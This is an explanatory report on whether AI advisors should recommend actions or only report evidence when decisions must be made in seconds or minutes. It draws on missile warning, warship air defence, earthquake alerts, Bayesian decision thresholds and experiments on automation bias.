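# Should AI advisors recommend action or only report evidence under extreme time pressure?

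## From detection to action: the forms machine advice can take

A decision-support system is a machine that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Such systems go back to the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early ones worked through intricate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. People rely on them in missile-warning centres, warships, hospital wards, cockpits and stock exchanges, where a response may have to come within minutes or seconds. In all these fields, designers have had to choose whether the machine only shows what its sensors picked up or also interprets the signal and proposes what to do. AI has made more of this interpretation and advice possible. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that some military systems can now generate courses of action as well as locate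 forces, though most of these systems are still in research and development.

### One warning, several outputs

Suppose a warship is patrolling a tense strait when its radar picks up an aircraft heading towards the ship. The aircraft has just left a coastal airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The table gives an invented example of what the officer on watch would see under each form of output.

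| Form of output | What the officer sees | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence report | Range 32 nautical miles, speed 380 knots, altitude 7,000 feet and rising, no reply to the identification signal | Work out what the aircraft is, then what to do about it |
| Assessment | "Probably hostile, high confidence" | Choose a response |
| Recommendation | "Engage with missile", or "Warn by radio" | Accept or refuse |
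| Action unless vetoed | "Firing in 20 seconds", with a button to stop it | Stop the launch in time, or let it run |
| Forced pause | Launch controls locked for 60 seconds, with no proposal | Use the minute to find out more, then decide |

An instruction is a recommendation that training or rules oblige the person to follow. It might look identical to any other recommendation on the screen, and the difference would show only when an officer refused it. The forced pause seems unsuitable on a warship, since an incoming missile keeps approaching during the pause. It suits activities that people can halt without serious harm, such as share trading.

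Real equipment often offers several of these forms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the modes of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. In the most manual mode, a sailor decides whether a radar track is friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to "identification friend or foe", a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A second mode assigns that identity automatically, which amounts to an assessment. A third picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew to engage them, and a fourth fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person halts it. Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile defence system, has nearly identical modes, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while Navy training favoured decisions by the crew.

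A recommendation and an action open to veto can rest on the same analysis and differ only in what happens if the human doesn't respond. If the officer spends the 20 seconds available to respond on something else, a system that only recommends launching a missile won't launch it, but a system that acts unless vetoed will. People under time pressure are often busy with something else, so whoever sets the default has already made much of the decision.

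### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers usually describe these differences with a scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. As Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the scheme divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, a ship's radar might do nearly all the work of acquiring information but none of the work of choosing a response.

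Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-point scale for the choice of a response. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion. From level 7 upwards the machine acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much the person learns about the action afterwards.

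The forms in the table fit this scheme fairly well. An evidence report ends with the first stage and an assessment with the second. A recommendation reaches the third stage, usually at level 4, and an action open to veto is level 6. The forced pause has no obvious place, because the machine acts by stopping things but then leaves all the analysis and choosing to people.

Manzey and colleagues used three closely related forms of advice in one experiment. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. One version of the aid named the fault and left the repair to the student. Another also listed the steps to take. The third carried out those steps itself once the student had confirmed them. Students with any of the aids could also open the underlying tank levels and flow readings, and for most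 faults two to four readings were enough to check the diagnosis. Each reading stayed on the screen for only ten seconds. This matters for any decision under time pressure, because checking advice uses some of the available time.

The researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what happens in real control rooms. The stages are therefore safer to use for describing a machine's output than for predicting how people will respond to it.

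### Why "evidence only" is a matter of degree

The first row of the table depends on a good deal of interpretation, even though it looks like pure fact. Aegis has a function called Drop-Track that removes tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for spurious tracks, such as clutter from bad weather. Crews could hardly work without such a filter, but whoever wrote its criteria had to judge what counts as an aircraft, and the operator's screen reflects that judgment.

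Missile warning shows the same thing at a larger scale. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 rulebook of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Later rules may have replaced it, but its account of warning is unusually explicit and has three parts: detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise, such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating events that threaten the United States from those that do not, and notification means sending the result to command centres. Each part has its own rate of anomalous reports, which staff can adjust but never bring to zero. So even detection, the step closest to raw fact, depends on a setting that somebody chose.

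The setting also varies with the audience. Commanders in a regional war face short-range missiles that arrive quickly, so they have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. Warning of an attack on the United States itself has to be nearly error-free. Hayes points out that the same satellites serve both. A dot on a regional commander's screen can therefore be more doubtful than one warning of an attack on the United States, although both look like evidence.

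Ranking and labelling move a report further from evidence towards advice. A list of tracks with the most dangerous at the top is already partly an assessment, and labelling a track "unknown" can prompt a different response from labelling it "unidentified". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people decided differently depending on whether the same information stressed possible gains or losses.

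When a machine reports data without interpreting it, the person on watch does not always do the interpreting. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that gave no answer. If time was short, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A machine that displayed only "no reply" would have left those sailors with a conclusion that someone else had written down years before. The practical questions for a designer are how far the machine interprets the data and whether the person can get back to the data underneath.

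### How much time there is

Decision time runs from the first warning to the last moment when an action can still help. It is always shorter than the event itself, because detecting the event and carrying out the decision also take time.

The best-known figures are for nuclear warning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. In that time, staff have to identify and assess the attack and bring the president into an emergency conference, and the forces then need time to launch. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two to three minutes at best. In a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media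 (2017), Bruce Blair, an expert on American nuclear command, said the warning team has three minutes to judge whether a missile is real and the president has about one minute. The estimates differ partly because the ten minutes include taking in the information as well as deciding, whereas NTI's two to three minutes cover only weighing the options.

Air defence crews have from about one minute to several minutes to decide whether to fire. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after first detecting it. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the Navy report that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A Patriot crew that destroyed a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about one minute, according to the UK government's summary of the inquiry.

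Other fields allow more or less time. Pilots of two airliners on converging courses may have well under a minute to act. Hospital staff have minutes when a heart stops, and often hours when an infection is turning into sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to it. Trading programs send and cancel orders in fractions of a second, so people can't review each order before it reaches the market. Instead, they set limits beforehand or halt trading afterwards.

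### Short by nature, or short by choice

A missile's flight time is fixed by physics, but the president has only a few minutes to decide because of a policy of keeping open the option to launch before the incoming warheads land. Some analysts therefore want to give up prompt launch. The Congressional Research Service reports their argument that a president who could not launch quickly would necessarily have time to wait for better information. The National Security Archive (2019) published a declassified critique from the Carter administration that accepted that a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes but objected to a policy that would require it. Defenders of prompt launch answer that a president is always free to delay, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

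*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study requested by Congress, identifies four ways to relieve the time pressure on a president: lengthen the time available, use it better, reduce the perceived need to decide quickly, or remove the option of deciding quickly. It advises against the last. Its recommendations include protecting the forces and communications that would have to survive a first strike, because a country that can absorb an attack and still respond has less reason to hurry. It also recommends better tools for presenting information to a president, and conference procedures that do not push the president towards making any decision. A machine that opened the conference by recommending a strike would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

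In targeting, much of the time pressure comes from the organisation itself. Kahn and colleagues' study of automation and military judgment recounts that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System during the war against Iran in 2026. The system combines sensor data to identify targets, and it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. A newer tool aims to supply fresh target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Some targets move or hide, and a commander who waits may lose them, but there is no such deadline for a building that will still be there tomorrow. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans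 can authenticate, critics warn*).

Haste is not always the problem. Kahn and colleagues think early press reports were probably wrong to say that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target that an AI system called Lavender produced. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Extra seconds of review would not have changed that level.

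Whether time pressure is imposed or chosen affects what a machine should output. When a collision is 20 seconds away, nobody can get more time, and the only question is how to use those seconds. But an organisation that has set its own tempo can slow down, so a lack of time to look at the evidence is a weak reason for it to rely on a recommendation.

### The case for each side

The argument for having AI advisors recommend action is that they take over the step people do worst under stress, turning facts into a choice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgment as a resource that fatigue, overload and emotional strain use up. On this view, a commander should consider handing over some analysis or decisions when keeping them all would leave her too little judgment for later tasks. Accurate evidence does not prevent mistakes if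 people are too strained to read it well. The crew of the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending while their own system correctly showed it climbing.

The argument for withholding a recommendation is that it keeps an independent human check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on its silence, against other available evidence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* holds that time pressure, heavy workload and high stakes all make it worse, but Kahn and colleagues write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that such conditions can increase or reduce it. Suppose the machine mistakes one harmless aircraft in ten for an attacker, and an officer working from the data makes the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent and the ship fires only when both identify an attacker, one harmless aircraft in a hundred comes under fire,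 compared with one in ten if the officer simply follows the machine.

Requiring the machine and the officer to agree lets more attackers through. If each independently misses one real attacker in ten, 19 in a hundred get through, compared with ten for the machine alone. Full independence is also hard to get when both rely on the same radar. An evidence display can produce automation bias too, since an operator who sees nothing on the screen may assume the sky is empty.

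## How evidence becomes a recommendation: probabilities, costs and thresholds

Turning a sensor reading into a recommended action takes two steps. The first is to estimate the probability of a threat, given the reading. The second is to compare that probability with a threshold, which depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed threat would each do. An assessment needs only the first step, but any machine that recommends action has a threshold built into it, even if its designers never wrote it down.

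### From a signal to a probability

Engineers usually rate a radar by how often it detects a real target and how often it reports one that isn't there. An operator looking at a report wants to know how probable it is that this target is real. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gets from the radar's ratings to that probability with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. (Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20%.) The rule is:

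posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is how often the threat is present, before taking any warning into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the threat is real than if it is not. A sensor that detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack has a likelihood ratio of 10,000.

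As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a missile attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years. A satellite with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 reports a launch. The odds of an attack rise from 1:1,000,000 to 1:100, so the probability is still only about 1%. Then an independent ground radar with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 also reports missiles. The odds become 10:1, a probability of 91%.

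The probability is only 1%, even with such a good satellite, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. In a million days there is one attack, which produces one true report, while the quiet days produce about 100 false ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When false alerts far outnumber the real targets that a system would catch, the probability that any one alert is right falls towards zero, even if each single case rarely produces a false alert. Most alarms about very rare threats will therefore be false, and improving the sensor helps only if its false alarms become about as rare as the threat.

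The base rate is usually the weakest number in the calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that there may be so little evidence behind these probabilities that the figures are fuzzy. Suppose a crisis leads analysts to raise the daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. The satellite's report alone now gives odds of 10 to 1, because the analysts' new view of the rival's intentions has raised the odds by as much as the ground radar's report did before.

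The absence of a signal can also be evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. American listeners last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers on 26 November. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines then sent reports such as "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters." But an American study that March had warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence. A fleet in Japan's Pacific island territories, by contrast, would normally have produced a lot of radio traffic. Silence was therefore more probable if the carriers were heading for Hawaii than if they were in those territories. The analysts may have meant only to report the evidence, which was that they had heard nothing, but their wording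 read like a reassuring assessment.

### When two sensors count as one

The jump from 1% to 91% requires the two sensors to err independently. If a single fault can set off both, the second report may add little or nothing. Once the satellite has reported a launch, the radar's likelihood ratio is the probability of its report if the attack is real, divided by the probability of its report if the satellite was wrong. If whatever caused the satellite's false alarm always causes one in the radar too, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 100.

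Even slight dependence between the sensors can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose that one in a hundred of the satellite's false reports comes from a cause that also triggers the radar, such as a test tape loaded into a shared computer. The radar's chance of agreeing with a false report rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000. Its likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 91, and the probability of attack after both reports drops from 91% to 48%. To notice the dependence, engineers would have to know about a fault that causes only one in a hundred false reports, from a satellite that gives a false report about once in 27 years.

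Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with the problem by treating dependent sources as one source. Their method also revises a source's credibility as its reports come in, which means going back over everything that source said earlier. This is slow and requires knowing which source each report came from. The same difficulty arises when an AI reads text, since ten news articles may all repeat one official's remark. One of the prompts in *The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) reminds the language model that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen.

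### From a probability to an action

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to:

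act if p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Each cost is the extra harm a wrong choice does compared with the right one. In missile warning, C_M therefore covers only what a prompt launch would have saved, such as missiles that the enemy would otherwise destroy on the ground. It excludes the rest of the harm from the attack, because launching missiles does not stop the warheads already on their way.

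Suppose a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as a missed one. The threshold for launching is then 100/101, or 99%. After both sensors have reported, the probability of an attack is 91%, so an assessment would read "attack likely" and a recommendation would read "do not launch". The two are consistent because 91% is high but still below the threshold. Now suppose an object is closing fast on a warship, and missing an attack would be ten times as bad as wasting an interceptor. The threshold for firing is 1/11, or 9%, so the machine should recommend firing at an object that is probably harmless if the probability of an attack is above 9%.

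Earthquake warning shows the effect of moving the threshold. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulated a warning system that had immediate, perfect information about the size and location of every earthquake. The system still made mistakes, because the same earthquake can shake a given site much more or less than expected. The results below are for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of gravity.

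| Alert when the probability of damage exceeds | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

No row is best for everyone. If damage costs 100 times as much as the precaution, a user who acts at 50% avoids 28% of the preventable cost of earthquakes. The same user avoids 80% by acting at 5%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. Crouching under a desk takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it often. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake warnings are a good reason for one.

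### The value judgement

The person under the desk and the reactor operator could be right to act differently on the same probability. Philosophers of science debated this point in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgements, because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain and "how sure we need to be" depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would require more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

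Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that reasoning but drew a different conclusion. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and must say whether it is safe. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. No single verdict suits both, because a mistake would be worse for the children. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each user weigh how bad each possible error would be. His argument resembles the modern case for an AI advisor that gives assessments without recommending action.

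Rudner anticipated this move, arguing that to report a probability of 91% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 91%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either. Rudner seems at least partly right about warning systems, since someone has to decide when a calculation is good enough to show and which probabilities count as "likely". But these choices are much smaller than the one in a recommendation. Recommending for or against launching requires comparing the harm of a mistaken launch with the harm of a missed one, which isn't necessary for calculating the 91%.

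### What a yes-or-no output leaves out

Many machines give only an alarm or no alarm, without a probability. This can support a decision equally well if the alarm's cut-off suits that decision. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) gives an example from non-destructive evaluation, which means inspecting a structure without damaging it. Engineers use a voltage reading to decide whether to make a repair. A yes-or-no signal led to the same expected cost as the full reading, about €1.4 million, as long as its cut-off suited the decision. With a cut-off taken from earlier work, the expected cost was €1.9 million, 34% more.

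An alarm that serves several users can't have a cut-off that suits them all. A cut-off also loses information when there is more than one sensor. Suppose two independent sensors each sound an alarm only when their evidence reaches a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If each has evidence with a ratio of 500, the combined ratio is 250,000, but neither alarm sounds. A graded alarm would keep some of this information.

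A bare recommendation also doesn't show how close the probability is to the launch threshold. The advisor would output "Do not launch" at 2% and at 98.9%, but an officer who knew it was 98.9% would put all available effort into getting one more observation.

### What it is worth to wait

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a standard way to think about that extra observation. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one. Between them, a test is worth its risks because its result could change her decision.

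The same reasoning shows what delay is worth. Suppose an officer thinks an approaching aircraft is 60% likely to be hostile, and that shooting down a harmless one and failing to stop a hostile one would be equally bad, each a loss of 100 units. Firing now has an expected loss of 40 and holding fire has an expected loss of 60, so without more information he should fire. But in 20 seconds he could check further, for example by seeing whether the aircraft turns away after a radio call. If the check is right nine times in ten, acting on its result reduces the expected loss to 10.

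Some hostile aircraft may get through while he waits. In this example, waiting is still better unless it would let through more than about 56% of the attackers he would otherwise have stopped. If he had started out 99% sure that the aircraft was hostile, the check would be pointless, because even a reassuring result would leave him 92% sure and he would fire anyway.

In the missile example, the probability after two reports is below the threshold, so the president would not launch yet. Waiting for a third sensor therefore loses nothing until the last moment when a launch is still possible. Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* modelled the American warning system in the 1980s and found accidental war significantly more likely under a policy of launch on warning than under launch under attack, which waits longer.

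An earthquake warning that waits for near-certainty may be accurate but arrive too late to use. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) point out in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that a large earthquake looks like a small one when it begins, so a system has to track it as it grows. A user 100 kilometres away who wants an alert for light shaking can have one after about 4 seconds. The strongest waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, which leaves that user about 24 seconds to act. A user 65 kilometres away who wants an alert only for much stronger shaking has to wait about 18 seconds, and by then the waves are less than a second away.

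Blum and Paté-Cornell turn this into a rule for intelligence analysts. At each step, the analyst compares the expected cost of raising the alarm now with the expected cost of raising it at each later time. If raising it now has the lowest expected cost, she does so. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and recalculates. Their model assumes that the crisis will certainly come eventually, so an alarm can be premature but never entirely false. That assumption might suit the Pacific in late 1941, but it would be dangerous for nuclear warning, where the hope is that the attack never comes.

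### Who sets the costs

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst has to use the decision maker's costs and attitude to risk rather than her own. The model doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree. The question of whose costs to use also arises for an AI advisor, because its costs might come from a commander, a company's engineers, or whatever behaviour its trainers happened to reward.

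People can agree on costs in advance when a decision recurs and the damage is easy to price. Minson and colleagues imagine a printing company whose presses would suffer $1,000 of damage in strong shaking and cost $200 to stop. Stopping them makes sense whenever damage is more than 20% likely, and the owner can set that threshold before any earthquake. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) calculates the expected total cost of each possible warning threshold beforehand. The best threshold differs from sensor to sensor and falls as the direct costs of a failure grow relative to the indirect ones. Thresholds for earthquake alerts have to be set in advance because nobody has time to approve an alert before it goes out.

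Nuclear launch is at the other extreme. The harm from not launching depends on how large the attack is and how many of the country's forces would survive it, and nobody knows either in advance. Even the average harm may be impossible to calculate. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* rejects the power law, a curve often fitted to the severity of wars, as a basis for such calculations because the average it implies is infinite. It still makes sense to agree beforehand on a rough ratio between the harm of a mistaken launch and that of a missed one. A president who has already considered whether that ratio is ten or a thousand is better prepared than one who first considers it during the emergency conference.

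An officer who is shown only a probability still needs a threshold for acting on it. Suppose two officers see the same figure of 91%. One thinks a false alarm would be five times as bad as a miss, so his threshold is 83% and he acts. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so her threshold is 99% and she holds back. Neither has misread the evidence, and the outcome depends on who is on duty. Rudner complained that scientists who ignore their value judgements end up making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and an officer with three minutes to decide is hardly in a better position. An organisation can avoid this by showing an agreed threshold next to the probability, but "91%, launch threshold 99%" is in effect a recommendation not to launch.

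### How far to trust an AI's probabilities

All of this assumes that the probability is sound. AI systems have become very good at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The organisation behind ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with elite human "superforecasters", says that AI models have likely matched them on the test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete.

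These contests ask about events such as elections, which develop over weeks or months as public evidence accumulates. Some questions also come with a market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI advisor on a warship would have only seconds, and no market price, to help it judge whether a radar track is an airliner.

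A recommendation also depends on a harder type of forecast than an assessment does, because a machine comparing firing with waiting has to predict what would follow from each. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still put AI behind the best humans. He also writes that good forecasters, both human and AI, have been wrong about the progress of AI itself year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

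Setting a minimum probability could be disastrous in missile warning, though it is sensible in a forecasting contest, where one overconfident answer can ruin a score. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winning bots in one survey, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the habit most closely linked to doing better. But if a missile-warning AI never went below 1%, the satellite's report alone would raise the odds of attack from 1:99 to about 101:1. That is just over the 99% threshold, so the AI would recommend a launch before the radar had reported anything.

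Researchers check a forecaster by collecting many of its 90% predictions and counting how many came true. Nobody can do this for nuclear missile attacks, because there has never been one. An AI could estimate how often a sensor gives false reports from years of records of days without an attack, but the base rate would still be largely guesswork. If the true daily chance of attack were one in ten million instead of one in a million, the same two reports would put the probability of an attack at 50%. If it were one in 100,000, they would put it at 99%, the threshold for launch.

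## Experiments comparing evidence displays with recommendations

A machine can calculate the right probability and still do harm if people misuse its advice. Researchers have studied how people use different forms of advice since at least 1990, when William Crocoll and Bruce Coury asked volunteers to identify aircraft with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid gave some volunteers information about each aircraft's status, others a recommendation, and others both. Every version helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among volunteers who had only status information.

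A single average would have hidden this pattern, because recommendations can look good or bad overall depending on how often the aid is wrong. Later experiments are most useful when they report the effects of right and wrong advice separately.

### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tail, and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status display" that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command display" that told them how to respond. The aids were right 70% of the time.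 The aircraft could stall if the pilot reacted wrongly or too late, which created the time pressure.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives the stall rates for both displays combined. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. At 70% reliability, the average stall rate is about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. If the stall rates stayed the same, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having none.

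When the displays were wrong, both made pilots perform worse, but the command display did more harm. Wrong advice also did more harm when it concerned a type of icing the pilots did not know well. Manzey and colleagues attribute most of the harm to pilots who followed the aid even though the movements they felt in the aircraft contradicted it. They also describe a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions. In that experiment, every aid helped when it was accurate, and wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid had named a single best decision.

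Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, thought a command display might be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would be very severe or when there is more time. This advice works for many cockpit problems but gives no clear answer for a missile warning, where time is short and a wrong action would be catastrophic.

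The status display also gave an assessment, "ice on the tail", rather than raw evidence. The pilots' raw evidence was the shaking of the aircraft and the feel of the controls, and the assessment alone led many of them to disregard it.

### Recommendations that improved decisions

Recommendations did better in an experiment on uninhabited vehicles such as drones. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose which of two vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The students had 60 seconds per mission to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, adjusting these figures for any obstacles on its path, such as traffic. The system recommended a vehicle on half the missions, and its recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

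With recommendations, students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions, compared with 85% without them. Their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds on average instead of 17.4. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, so students and machine together were more accurate than either alone. To reach 89%, the students must have overruled at least a third of the wrong recommendations.

Students did slightly worse on a second task when they received recommendations. About two-thirds of the students also saw graphs of the scores the system had calculated for each vehicle, and the graphs sometimes contained errors. After each mission, they had three seconds to say whether the system's information had been accurate. They answered correctly 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra mistake in a hundred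 missions.

Gegoff and colleagues expected the graphs to help most when there was no recommendation, because students would then have more reason to study them. Students do seem to have studied the graphs harder in that case, but they were right 86% of the time, no better than students who had only the map and the figures. Accuracy improved significantly only when the graphs came with a recommendation, reaching 91%. A direct test of whether the graphs helped more with a recommendation than without one was inconclusive, so this is weak evidence that people need a recommendation to benefit from seeing the evidence. The result still counts against the assumption that people who look at evidence more carefully will decide better.

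Several things may explain why the students coped with wrong advice so much better than the pilots did. The screen showed them all the numbers they needed to check a recommendation, and they used less than a third of the available time. They also learned after every mission whether the recommendation had been right, and someone on watch for a missile attack would never get that feedback.

### When an assessment is no safer

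Withholding the recommendation does not always reduce automation bias. In the space-capsule experiment described earlier, Manzey and colleagues gave some of their 56 students only a diagnosis of the fault and gave others the repair steps as well. They predicted more automation bias with aids that did more, but they found it in every aided group, and it did not depend on how much the aid did.

Their second experiment suggests why. Some students followed a wrong diagnosis because they had not checked all the relevant readings. Others saw a contradictory reading and discounted it, and some opened the right reading without taking in what it meant. Withholding the list of repair steps would not prevent these errors, because they all begin with the diagnosis. An advisor that announces "attack likely" could lead to the same errors even if it never proposed a launch.

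A fairer test of evidence alone would give one group only instruments, as did an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had only these instruments. The rest also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Gauges that entered the red zone returned to normal after 10 seconds, so a student who reacted too slowly missed the event. Of the 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction about six.

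Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always right. When the aid was right, these students responded correctly to 94% of events, compared with 82% for students with instruments alone. When it failed to mention an event, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for the instruments-only group. They followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

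Excessive trust doesn't seem to be why the students followed the aid's mistakes. Afterwards, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions had been correct, when 94% had been. An organisation therefore can't rule out automation bias by asking its staff whether they trust an aid.

### What time pressure adds

The clearest evidence that people rely more on a machine when rushed comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

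The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The increase is modest, but the participants were experts doing a familiar task. The AI gave only an assessment, so time pressure can increase reliance on an AI even when it doesn't recommend an action.

Whether this reliance did harm depends on the measure. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. These errors made up about 7% of AI-assisted estimates both with and without the countdown. The average error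 in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

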